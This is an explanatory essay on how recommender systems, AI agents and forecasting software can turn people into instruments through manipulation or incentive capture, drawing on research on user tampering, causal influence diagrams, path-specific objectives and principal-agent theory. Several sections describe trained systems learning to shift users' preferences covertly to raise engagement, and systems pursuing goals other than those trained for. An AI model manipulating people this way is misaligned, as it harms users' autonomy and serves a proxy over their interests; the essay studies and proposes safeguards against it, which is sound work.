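# People and institutions as instruments of automated systems: manipulation and incentives

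## What it means to be an instrument of an automated system

Software now chooses much of what people watch and read, assigns errands and shifts, and gives institutions the forecasts they act on. Makers build each of these systems to produce a particular result, which often depends on people clicking, driving, signing or refusing. A person or organisation is an instrument of an automated system when their acts serve an objective of the system that they do not know about or would not endorse.

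Here are three examples. A woman opens a video app after dinner. A recommender system, which is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, selects her videos. Its designers set it to maximise engagement, which is measured activity such as her clicks, replies and viewing time. A courier accepts a job through a different app and carries a package across town. The order came from an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to plan and take actions, such as sending messages or payments, with little supervision. The order doesn't include the purpose of the delivery. An employee of a health insurer decides how long the company will pay for a patient's care. Software forecasts the number of days, and her managers have told her to keep to the forecast.

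The viewer is a target of influence. The software gains if she does more of something or comes to like something she did not like before. The courier performs an act that the software cannot, and his tastes and opinions do not matter as long as the package arrives. The employee also performs acts, but the more important party in her case is the insurer. This institution has delegated a judgement to software and instructed its staff to accept the result. In any delegation, a principal wants something done and a delegate does it. (Economists call the delegate "the agent", which is easily confused with AI agents.) The insurer is formally the principal and the software its delegate, but to the employee it can look as if the software is the principal and the insurer its delegate.

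A system can get people to serve its objective through manipulation or incentive capture. Manipulation influences people by bypassing their judgement, often without their noticing. Incentive capture, a term used here because there is no settled one, occurs when pay, rankings, penalties or metrics lead people to serve the objective without anyone deceiving them. The viewer is exposed mainly to manipulation and the employee mainly to incentive capture. The courier is harder to classify. He knows the fee and accepts it willingly, but the purpose of the delivery is hidden from him, though couriers seldom know what their parcels are for anyway. If the order included a false story about the package, it would be deception.

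### What a system's goal is

Saying that software has a goal need not imply that it has an inner life. A thermostat has a goal in the sense that somebody chose a temperature and the device switches the heating on and off until the room reaches it. In the same sense, an automated system's goal is the objective that people programmed or trained it to raise. Usually the objective is a number calculated from data, and the system follows a procedure that favours whatever raises that number. Sometimes programmers write the procedure themselves. In reinforcement learning, they write the objective, then the system tries actions and the training process adjusts it toward those that lead to more reward.

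The number is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. The company behind the video app wants satisfied customers, but satisfaction is hard to measure minute by minute, so it counts clicks instead. Anything that raises clicks counts as success, even if it satisfies no one.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, go further and speak of a system's intent. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They say this implies nothing about moral status or a theory of mind, and that designers remain responsible for what they build. The definition is meant to separate chance behaviour from behaviour that belongs to a systematic pattern. One test they consider is whether a system would act differently if its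 actions had different effects. Suppose angry posts hold a user's attention, but begin to bore her after some months. If the feed switches to flattery and her attention stays high, its behaviour looks directed at holding her attention. If it keeps showing her angry posts, the earlier success may have been an accident.

Even a simple program that predicts clicks, retrained every night on fresh data, would pass this test, because it would also move from anger to flattery. Few people would say that it plans, and Carroll and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on what should count as planning here. They also cite research in which systems that performed perfectly in training pursued different goals in unfamiliar circumstances, so a trained system does not always pursue what its training rewarded. "The system's goal" can therefore mean the objective its designers wrote down or the one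 its behaviour reveals, and the two can differ.

### Wiener's machine and Kant's "merely"

The worry about people being used as parts of machines is older than any of this software. Its best-known statement is in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the revised text of 1954, he wrote that when an organisation uses people "as cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that the raw material is flesh and blood, because whatever serves as an element in a machine "is in fact an element in the machine". He had in mind bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as much as electrical machines. Wiener was blunter in the first edition, which he devoted to a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings" and in which he criticised organisations where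 all orders come from above and none return.

Wiener thought the real danger was that some person or group would use machines to tighten their hold over everybody else, not that machines would take control by themselves. Père Dubarle, a French Dominican, had imagined a *machine à gouverner* that would run a state, but Wiener thought the machines of his day were far too crude for that. He recalled Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, where machines that cannot otherwise act conquer mankind by using men as their "subordinate organs", but he advised readers not to take it too seriously, since nobody in Butler's time understood automata. Still, he compared machines that learn to the djinnee in the bottle, and warned that such a machine need not decide as we would have, or even in a way we could accept.

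The warning covers two different situations. Someone may be using other people through the machine, or the machine may be following a learned objective that nobody chose. The person being used may be unable to tell which.

Every postal worker is an element in a machine, but Wiener does not explain how to tell when being one is wrong. Most discussions of that question go back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that we must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" is important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* observes that customers use waiters to get a meal and waiters use customers to get tips, and neither is objectionable.

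Kant gives the example of a borrower who promises to repay a loan but does not intend to. He says the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated this way. Philosophers have read this remark in several ways. The most useful reading here, which the encyclopedia takes from Onora O'Neill, is that people can consent to being used in some way only if they could prevent it by withholding their agreement. By this standard, a customer tricked into an expensive repair cannot consent because she does not know what the repairman is really doing. A mugging victim cannot consent either because, although he knows what is happening, refusing would not stop it.

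There are good reasons to doubt that informed, voluntary agreement settles the matter. The encyclopedia describes a mother who cannot afford a good education for her children. A rich man offers to pay for it if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the terms, and he does not threaten to make her worse off, but many people still think he is just using her. This objection bears directly on incentive capture, because a driver who knows exactly how an app calculates his bonus, and who has no other way to pay the rent, is more like the mother than like the customer with the broken refrigerator.

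Missing consent is also weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it first appears. Lost hikers who quietly follow a stranger down a mountain use his knowledge of the terrain without asking him. A husband who lies to his sister-in-law to protect a surprise party gives her no chance to object. A courier may deliver a birthday present without being told what is in the package. Few people would call any of these a serious wrong.

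The Kantian idea is hard to apply to software because the fuller accounts of "using" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy require an agent who intentionally does something to or with another person, and who intends that person's presence or participation to help. Software may have no such intentions. One reply is to use the thinner notion of intent in Carroll and colleagues. Another is to look at the person being used. Some accounts in the encyclopedia depend on what the user of another person could reasonably believe, and others on whether the person used did in fact understand and agree. The latter apply to software far better, because a courier can be ignorant of a purpose, or unable to refuse, whatever goes on inside the system that hired him. They don't establish who is to blame, but if the software has no intentions, any blame has to fall on the people who built it, deployed it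 or gave it the task.

The encyclopedia leaves open whether using information about a person, such as a record of her social media activity, counts as using the person. If it does, the viewer is a means to the company's ends even when the feed changes nothing about her.

### Four axes of manipulation

Definitions of manipulation differ enough that two researchers can disagree about whether the same feed manipulates anyone. Carroll and colleagues compare the definitions along the axes of incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

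Under one definition, a system has an incentive to influence people if changing their behaviour, beliefs or preferences increases the reward it receives in training. For example, a recommender may increase measured engagement by steering users into a long video series, which they keep watching after six episodes because of the time they have already put in. An incentive does not prove manipulation, since a system with too little data or training may never learn that this kind of influence increases its reward.

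The literature disagrees on whether manipulation requires intent. Some authors say that a manipulator must mean to exploit the other person's weaknesses. Others require only an aim and some recklessness about how to achieve it, and at least one definition written for language models leaves intent out. Legal systems also differ. Carroll and colleagues note that manipulation of financial markets must be intentional to count as such in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom.

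Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because it distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and assents to it, and from coercion, where she knows but does not assent. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, which can also work entirely through true statements. For example, telling a friend about recent crashes may be enough to keep her off a plane. It is unclear how much a person has to be unaware of. Most users of a video app know that software picks the clips, fewer have any idea what it maximises, and its own engineers may not understand why it picked a particular one.

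Organ donation complicates the idea that harm is a requirement. Where the state registers everyone as a donor unless they opt out, many more people are on the register, largely because of inertia. The policy bypasses people's judgement, but it saves lives. One can still object that it overrides their autonomy, but then the dispute is about what counts as harm. Harm is also hard to measure. To say that a feed harmed someone by shifting her preferences, one needs an idea of how they would have shifted without it, and people change all the time for reasons unrelated to software.

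A single event can count as manipulation on some axes and not on others. Suppose a recommender is still trying out actions more or less at random to see what reward they earn. It shows a user a run of clips that leaves her miserable and keeps her watching until three in the morning, and she has no idea why. The behaviour raises the reward, is covert and does harm, but the system did not plan it and may never repeat it. This is manipulation under a definition that does not require intent, though Carroll and colleagues find such a definition somewhat too lax. If intent is required, it is an accident. Because the clips earned reward, training will tend to make such runs more frequent, so an accident can become a pattern without anyone having decided on it.

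Some researchers would resolve this by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues offer the counterexample of software that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster. Its purpose is to change what pupils believe, and a pupil can sensibly ask for that. The broad definition of manipulation given earlier, influence that bypasses a person's judgement, excludes this software and does not depend on intent or harm.

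It also leaves out most incentive capture, so that needs its own name. Incentive capture is closer to coercion, which narrows someone's acceptable options to one but leaves their reasoning intact, since taking the only tolerable option is rational. Pay and penalties also work through sound reasoning, and whether they amount to coercion depends on how bad the alternatives are.

### Four questions to ask of a case

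The Kantian tests and the four axes suggest what to find out about anyone who may be an instrument of an automated system:

- Whose objective do the person's acts serve?
- Does the person know it?
- Can they refuse at a tolerable cost?
- Would they agree if they knew?

The objective is often less obvious than it seems, because there may be several. The software behind the viewer's feed works to raise a number, a company earns money when that number rises, and an advertiser may be paying the company. The viewer may be content to serve one of these aims and not another. People may also know only part of what a system is for. The insurance employee can see the forecast on her screen without knowing whether its makers built it to predict patients' recovery or to hold down costs. A right to refuse is worth little if the consequences keep everyone from using it. The courier who turns down an odd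 job loses a fee, while the employee who departs from the forecast may be risking her job.

It is hardest to establish whether someone would agree if they knew, because that situation did not occur. Months of recommendations may also have changed what the viewer wants. If so, she may now sincerely approve of the feed that changed her, and it is unclear whether her earlier or present preferences should decide. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month and, once a change has happened, whether they approve of it. They admit that this still requires value judgements and that platforms have a conflict of interest over some of the answers.

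## Theory: when a trained system gains by changing people

A recommender rewarded for clicks can increase its reward by predicting better what a viewer will click, or by changing her so that she clicks more often or more predictably. Designers usually intend the first, but a click earns the same reward either way. Researchers can often tell from the structure of a task, before training a system on it, whether changing people could increase the reward. Removing that possibility without also blocking changes that people would welcome is much harder.

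### Causal influence diagrams

Influence diagrams began as an aid for human decision-makers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them instead to predict what a machine learning system will do if training makes it good at its objective. A causal influence diagram consists of nodes, which stand for variables, and arrows, which stand for direct causal influence and never form a loop. There are three kinds of node:

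- A decision node, shown as a square, is a choice that the system makes.
- A utility node, shown as a diamond, is a quantity that training raises.
- A structure node, shown as a circle, is anything else that matters.

An arrow into a decision node marks information that the system has when it chooses.

In a single round of recommendation, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The viewer's original opinions are a structure node. An arrow runs from them to the system's model of her opinions, and another runs from the model to the decision. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, since she can click only on what she sees. It also affects clicks indirectly, along a path of arrows from the posts, through her opinions after reading them, to the clicks.

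A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when it can alter its reward by changing that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to a utility node. The viewer's influenced opinions lie on such a path, but her original opinions do not, because she formed them before the system acted. The system would gain if it could choose her original opinions, but it cannot. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) says that earlier work did not clearly make this distinction and overstated incentives by counting events that a system cannot feasibly bring about.

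A real feed makes a long series of recommendations. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) diagrams a recommender that learns over many rounds. Each round has a square for the recommendation, a diamond for the reward and a circle for the system's record of the viewer's recent clicks and other behaviour. The record informs the recommendation, the viewer's response updates the record, and the reward depends on the updated record.

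Kasirzadeh and Evans use an example to explain why this is not enough. Alice and Bob are students who clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle in each round, for interests that the record doesn't show. Arrows run from these interests to the next record, and from each recommendation to the interests of the following round, since what people read can change their interests.

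Suppose the rounds are days. Monday's recommendation affects Monday's click and therefore Monday's reward, as the designers intended. It also affects the viewer's interests on Tuesday, which affect Tuesday's click and reward. Because this second path passes through the viewer's interests, the system can have an instrumental control incentive over them. The software needs no representation of her interests for this to happen. Training only has to favour early recommendations that tend to be followed by more clicks.

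### A ten-round example

Suppose a viewer clicks on ordinary content with probability 0.5. She clicks on content X with probability 0.3 the first three times she sees it. The exposure changes her, and from then on she clicks on X with probability 0.8. The table gives the expected total clicks from showing her only ordinary content or only X.

| Rounds | Ordinary content | Content X |
|---|---|---|
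| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

X loses a total of 0.6 clicks over the first three rounds and gains 0.3 in each later round, so it breaks even after five rounds and is ahead from the sixth. A system that maximises clicks over ten rounds will show X from the start. A system that maximises clicks over only the next round will never show X, because X yields 0.3 clicks in that round and the alternative yields 0.5. Many training methods fall between these extremes, because they multiply the value of a click by a fixed discount factor for every round of delay. If the rounds go on indefinitely, X gives the higher discounted total whenever that factor is above about 0.74.

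Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive more exactly, using a counterfactual. The system's choices stay as they are, but a variable takes the value it would have had under some other choice. If the expected reward would then differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive on that variable. In the same example, ten rounds of X yield 6.5 clicks. They would yield only 3.0 if the viewer's tastes had stayed as ordinary content would have left them, so the other 3.5 clicks come from changing her tastes.

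Now suppose that exposure raises the probability only to 0.55. Over ten rounds the later gains add up to 0.35 of a click, which is less than the 0.6 lost by choosing X, so choosing X no longer increases total clicks. The diagram stays the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives, because it works without the quantities. It also requires whoever draws the diagram to know what causes what.

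Over a longer period, though, even the weaker effect produces a net gain, starting in the sixteenth round. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result for a simplified setting in which a user can change only once, permanently. If the changed user yields a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged user could, influencing her becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead. Together these results make it likely that a recommender trained on long-term engagement can gain by changing its users. The size of the gain depends on how much and how fast users change and how long they stay, and a diagram can't show these quantities.

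### An incentive is not yet a behaviour

Much of machine learning assumes that a system's outputs have no effect on the data it will see next. A recommender breaks this assumption whenever its recommendations change its audience. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users want or by changing who uses it, for instance if inflammatory stories drive moderate readers away.

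Such a shift can be good. A system that warns drivers of collisions makes its own predictions false when it works, because the drivers brake. Shifts that the system did not cause do not count, such as when snow changes the inputs to a crash predictor trained on summer data.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three claims about incentives. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if the system, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance would explain. It is *pursued* if the system does it. For example, if some readers are harder to predict than others, a recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive those readers away. The incentive is not revealed if the training method never registers the effect of recommendations on the audience. Even when the incentive is revealed, the system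 may not pursue it, for instance because it can raise its score more by improving its predictions.

A change in the training method can reveal a hidden incentive. In population-based training, engineers run many copies of a system and periodically replace the worst performers with copies of the best. Suppose each copy learns only from the next click, but a few happen to show X. If the engineers compare total clicks every ten rounds, the copies that showed X score higher, 6.5 to 5.0, and the procedure makes more of them. Selection therefore rewards changing the viewer, even though no copy plans ahead. The engineers may not notice, because they have not changed the objective.

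Kasirzadeh and Evans make a similar distinction about "user tampering", in which a recommender manipulates users' opinions to raise long-term engagement. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by influencing users' interests. The system "exploits" it if its learned policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect interests. Researchers can simulate that condition but can't observe it on a platform with real users, so it is much harder to show there that a feed exploits tampering than to show that it could.

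### Short horizons

One remedy is to train the system on immediate clicks only. In the example, it would never start a viewer on X. But if something else had already given her a taste for X, the system would keep showing it to her, because 0.8 is more than 0.5.

Short horizons also favour some kinds of influence. Clickbait gains a click now but reduces trust later, and a system that optimises only one round ahead does not account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon accounts for such losses, but it also allows a system to carry out influence that takes many steps and to benefit from it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. A short horizon can also make a system worse at its intended task, such as teaching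 something that takes several lessons.

It is also hard to make sure that a system really is short-sighted, as population-based training shows. Krueger and colleagues propose rotating systems among separate copies of the environment, so that each system moves on before it can benefit from the changes it made. This works only if there are more copies than rounds between one selection and the next. Otherwise a system can return in time to benefit from its earlier changes.

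### Ignoring the path through the user

A different remedy lets the system plan ahead but doesn't reward it for changing people. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts, instead of the clicks it gets. The model has to predict what the viewer would have clicked with her original opinions. If its training data include clicks from people whom earlier posts had already influenced, the predictions, and therefore the reward, reflect that influence. One way to avoid this is to train the model on posts that people saw individually.

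Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Few people would want a company to write down which beliefs its software should reward, so it may be better to remove any incentive to control them. A path-specific objective does this by counting only the effects on reward that do not pass through the delicate part. The designers replace the delicate part's values with those it would have had if the system had taken some default action.

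In the ten-round example, the delicate part is the viewer's taste for X. With ordinary content as the default, the calculation treats her taste as unchanged, so ten rounds of X score only 3.0, compared with 5.0 for ordinary content. The system therefore shows ordinary content, however far ahead it plans.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with software that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a man is standing on the short path. An ordinary system pushes him into the river and collects 10. A system with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because its score treats him as still standing there even if it pushes him. If he falls in by accident, it will take the short way. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but gains nothing by causing them.

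Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer a system with neither incentive, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. But the system may still change people as a side effect of pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need a further assumption, which they call stability, that influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. The assumption fails if, for example, the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise him. A system that serves interesting content would then radicalise him without gaining anything from the change.

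The method is also hard to apply. Designers have to make an ethical choice about what counts as delicate, and to observe or estimate things like beliefs. To score the tenth showing of X, they need to know how the viewer would respond to it with the tastes she would have had if she had never seen the first nine. Farquhar and colleagues concede that experiments cannot in general identify such effects over more than one step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

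A simpler version freezes a model of the user's preferences and scores everything against it. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that frozen models go out of date. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, the system will keep showing her little political content. To update the model properly, its designers would have to distinguish the changes in her preferences that the feed caused from those it did not.

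### Penalties for unnatural change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to make that separation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Before deploying a recommender, a company would use past data to estimate how the recommender would shift users' preferences. It would then compare this estimate with shifts it considers safe, and penalise the recommender for departing from them. One safe reference point is users' initial preferences. The other is a "natural" shift, since people's preferences also change without software. Ideally, this would be how a user's tastes would develop if she had access to all content and could take all of it in. Nobody has data on such a user, so Carroll and colleagues approximate her with one who receives random recommendations.

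However, random recommendations can also change preferences. Suppose a random recommender picks X half the time. After five rounds, there is an even chance that the viewer has seen X at least three times and so acquired the taste for it. Suppose a company scores its own system only by the "natural" preferences that result from these random recommendations. In the sixth round, X scores 0.55, the average of 0.3 without the taste and 0.8 with it, while ordinary content scores 0.5. The system switches to X, although the actual viewer has never seen it and will click with probability 0.3. After three rounds of X, she acquires the taste for it. If the company had used her initial preferences instead, the system would never have shown her X.

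Carroll and colleagues hedge against such problems by adding three scores, based on the user's current, initial and natural preferences. They admit that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the method will also penalise some harmless changes.

### Which changes are legitimate

People want some of those changes. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that the remedies above fail to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that causal analysis alone can't do so. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He would benefit from a recommender that gave him the taste. Someone else may enjoy a film but wish she didn't.

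One proposal is for recommenders to learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. People also care how their preferences change, and may accept a change that comes from study or experience but not one that comes from someone trying to change them. A recommender could therefore ask for consent before showing content likely to change the user, much as film ratings warn audiences. It could also show users its estimate of their preferences and let them correct it.

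This seems a better test than naturalness because it gives weight to what the person thinks of the change. But a system can only ask for consent if it can predict how each recommendation will affect someone, which raises the estimation problem again. Meta-preferences can also change, though Ashton and Franklin think they are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender might change meta-preferences first and then obtain consent to everything that follows, but they leave open how easy that would be.

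Reinforcement learning usually assumes a single fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper instead lets the reward function change with a person's state of mind, which the system can influence. In its main example, software can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates exposure at minus 100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at plus 100. If the software adds up his ratings at each round, converting him gives a higher total than leaving him alone from the third round on. The software should never show him such material according to his original preferences, but always should according to his later ones.

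Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same mathematics, such as one about a boy who hates his first piano lessons and later loves to play. So the mathematics alone doesn't determine which self should decide. They compare eight objectives a designer might choose and find a weakness in each.

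| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock her in or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | Hers as she would have become without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on that |
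| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | That of every self she could become | Often only inaction satisfies them all |

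Under initial reward, a system can't raise its score by changing a person's preferences, but it can still serve that person badly. In a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that optimizes for that ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps him at it because it still optimizes for his original ambition.

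Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the last objective in the table, allows influence only if every self that the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. It gives the strongest protection, but it relies on knowing what inaction is. So does their definition of influence, which compares how a person changes with how she would have changed if the system had done nothing. For a feed, doing nothing could mean a blank screen, posts in date order, a random selection or no app at all, and each would leave the viewer with somewhat different tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, and say that designers should be more cautious about influence where defining it is especially hard.

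Better data would not remove the problem, because their analysis already assumes the designer knows every preference a person could have and how each would arise. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

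## Theory: how pay, rankings and metrics direct people toward a system's goal

A courier app can influence a courier by changing what he earns for a delivery or how many jobs it offers him. It rarely needs to change what he wants, which is one way a video feed can raise its score with a viewer. Economists have studied influence through rewards for half a century, mostly between owners, managers and employees, and much of their analysis also applies to software.

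### The principal-agent problem

A principal who delegates gives someone else some authority to decide. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) point out that if both parties look after their own interests, the delegate will not always do what is best for the principal. A health insurer may want sound decisions about patients' care, but the employee who makes them also wants to go home on time and stay out of trouble with her managers.

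These differing aims would do little harm if the insurer could see everything. Economists use the term hidden action when a principal cannot observe what a delegate does. For example, the insurer does not know whether the employee read the patient's file or just copied the software's forecast. The term hidden information applies when the delegate knows something relevant that the principal does not. The employee may have learned by phone that the patient lives alone. Without a record of the call, the insurer cannot tell whether an extra week of care was generous or necessary.

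Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of a delegate's divergence from the principal's interests into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the delegate spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the "residual loss" from the divergence that remains. They count budgets, pay policies and operating rules as monitoring, along with watching people. They think the divergence generally can't be removed without cost, and they find it in universities, unions, government offices and the co-authoring of their own paper. So a delegate's departure from the principal's wishes does not by itself show that anything unusual has gone wrong.

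They also warn against treating a firm as a person. They describe it as a legal fiction that connects many contracts, and say its behaviour, much like that of a wheat market, is the outcome of many people's conflicting aims. If they are right, software turns an insurer into an instrument by changing the terms on which particular managers, employees and suppliers deal with one another.

### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

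In 1975, Steven Kerr gave a common failure of such terms its best-known name, the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) cite an example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In 1989, a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils answers to the statewide test of basic skills to improve her performance rating. The rating rewarded high scores, though the people who introduced it presumably wanted pupils to learn.

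Kerr encouraged organisations to reward the behaviour they wanted. According to *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), much of the later research on accounting and control reduced this advice to incentive pay, and treated measurement and reward as enough to produce the right behaviour. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) objects that leaving goodness entirely to the organisation asks the impossible of it and demeans the people in it. The objection is also practical, because people often do useful work that nobody measures or pays for, and a reward can draw them away from it.

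### A worker with two tasks

In the simplest economic models, a worker has one task, and a stronger incentive leads her to do more of it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, she divides her attention among several tasks, so incentive pay affects which tasks she does as well as how hard she works.

Suppose a worker has ten hours. She spends *m* hours on work that her institution measures and *u* hours on work that it does not, such as answering a worried customer's questions. Each measured hour earns her a reward *b*. She also cares about the unmeasured work, and her satisfaction from it is worth 8√u to her. She chooses the split that maximises

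b·m + 8√u, where m + u = 10.

One more hour of measured work is worth *b* to her. A little more unmeasured work is worth 4/√u per hour, which falls as *u* grows. She shifts time between the tasks until the two values are equal, so u = 16/b². (If *b* is below about 1.26, the formula gives more than ten hours, so she spends the whole day on unmeasured work.) The true value of her day to the institution is m + 6√u.

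| Reward b | Unmeasured hours u | Measured hours m | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 18.97 |
| 4/3 | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 9.75 | 12.75 |

Raising the reward from 2 to 4 increases measured output from 6 to 9 but reduces the value of the day from 18 to 15. An institution that looks only at measured output will think the raise was a success. The best reward is 4/3, and offering no reward is almost as good.

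The worker has no reason to object, because her pay rises from 12 to 36, which more than makes up for the fall in her satisfaction from 16 to 8. But pay only moves money from the institution to her, so it doesn't change the day's combined value to both of them, which falls from 34 to 23.

The result depends on how much the unmeasured work is worth to the institution. If it were worth only 2√u, the same raise would increase the value of the day from 10 to 11.

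Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model is more general. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, at some personal cost, and the institution pays a fixed sum plus a rate for whatever it can measure. When it can measure only the first of two tasks, the best rate depends on

B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the institution of a little more effort on the measured task and the unmeasured task, respectively. The fraction is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each additional unit of measured effort. The whole expression is the gain on the measured task minus the loss on the unmeasured one. Noise in the measurement and the worker's dislike of risk bring the best rate closer to zero. If the tasks help each other, as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, the fraction is negative and the best rate is higher.

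They also prove that the best contract sometimes contains no incentive. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her if he neglects those entirely. He doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours and has no preference between the tasks. If she offers any bonus for punctuality, he puts all his effort into finishing on time. On a fixed wage, he is willing to divide his time as she asks.

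This may help explain why so many employees receive a plain salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which found that the difficulty of measuring individual salespeople's results best predicted whether a company employed its own sales force or used independent representatives. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. These patterns fit the model, but the arrangements may differ for other reasons.

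Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that, where possible, one worker should do the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another should do the rest under weak ones. An institution can also restrict what workers do with their time instead of paying them to use it well.

### Software on either side of the contract

When a company delegates a job to software, the software optimizes a proxy for the company's goal, so its target differs from what the company wants. The company may also be unable to tell how the software gets its results, which is a form of hidden action.

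Suppose software whose objective contains only *m* replaces the worker in the example. It spends all ten hours on measured work, and the value of the day falls to 10. The human worker produced a value of 18 at a reward of 2 because she cared about the customers. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking without extra pay. A company can't rely on software to do unmeasured work unless someone includes that work in the objective or training happens to produce a similar disposition.

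Software can also set people's fees, rankings or penalties. Legally, these people still work for the company or sell to it, but in practice they become delegates of the software, because their rewards depend on how well they serve its objective.

The company might set its software to maximise *m* and let it choose *b*. The software tries a reward of 2 and records 6 measured hours, then tries 4 and records 9. It keeps the higher reward and tries 8. If the reward is money, the cost may stop the increases there, since going from 4 to 8 raises the pay bill from 36 to 78 for another three-quarters of an hour. But a higher place in a ranking may cost the company almost nothing. If workers value it as much as money, the software can keep strengthening the incentive while the value of their work falls.

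Nobody has to deceive the worker for this to happen. She can know the exact value of *b*, and everything the company tells her can be true. She doesn't have to understand the software either, because her choice depends only on the reward and on how she feels about the two kinds of work, not on the institution's true value, m + 6√u, or the software's objective. A publisher who notices which headlines a feed promotes, or a driver who follows a bonus across town, is in much the same position.

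Like the video feed, the software can influence people without understanding them. It can even meet its goal without anyone changing their behaviour, by sending more jobs to people who already neglect unmeasured work.

The health insurer uses software in both roles, because it delegates the forecast to software and then holds its employees to the result. An employee who knows that a patient lives alone has a reason to ignore that fact. If the forecast is wrong for that patient, the employee passes on a mistake she might have corrected if she had been free to decide.

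### When the metric becomes the value

The discussion so far has assumed that the worker's values stay the same. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how a metric can change them. In value capture, a person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still developing. Their surroundings present them with an explicit version of those values, usually simpler and often a number, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in some part of life without being adapted to their circumstances. In a later interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen names both technologies and institutions as sources of such versions.

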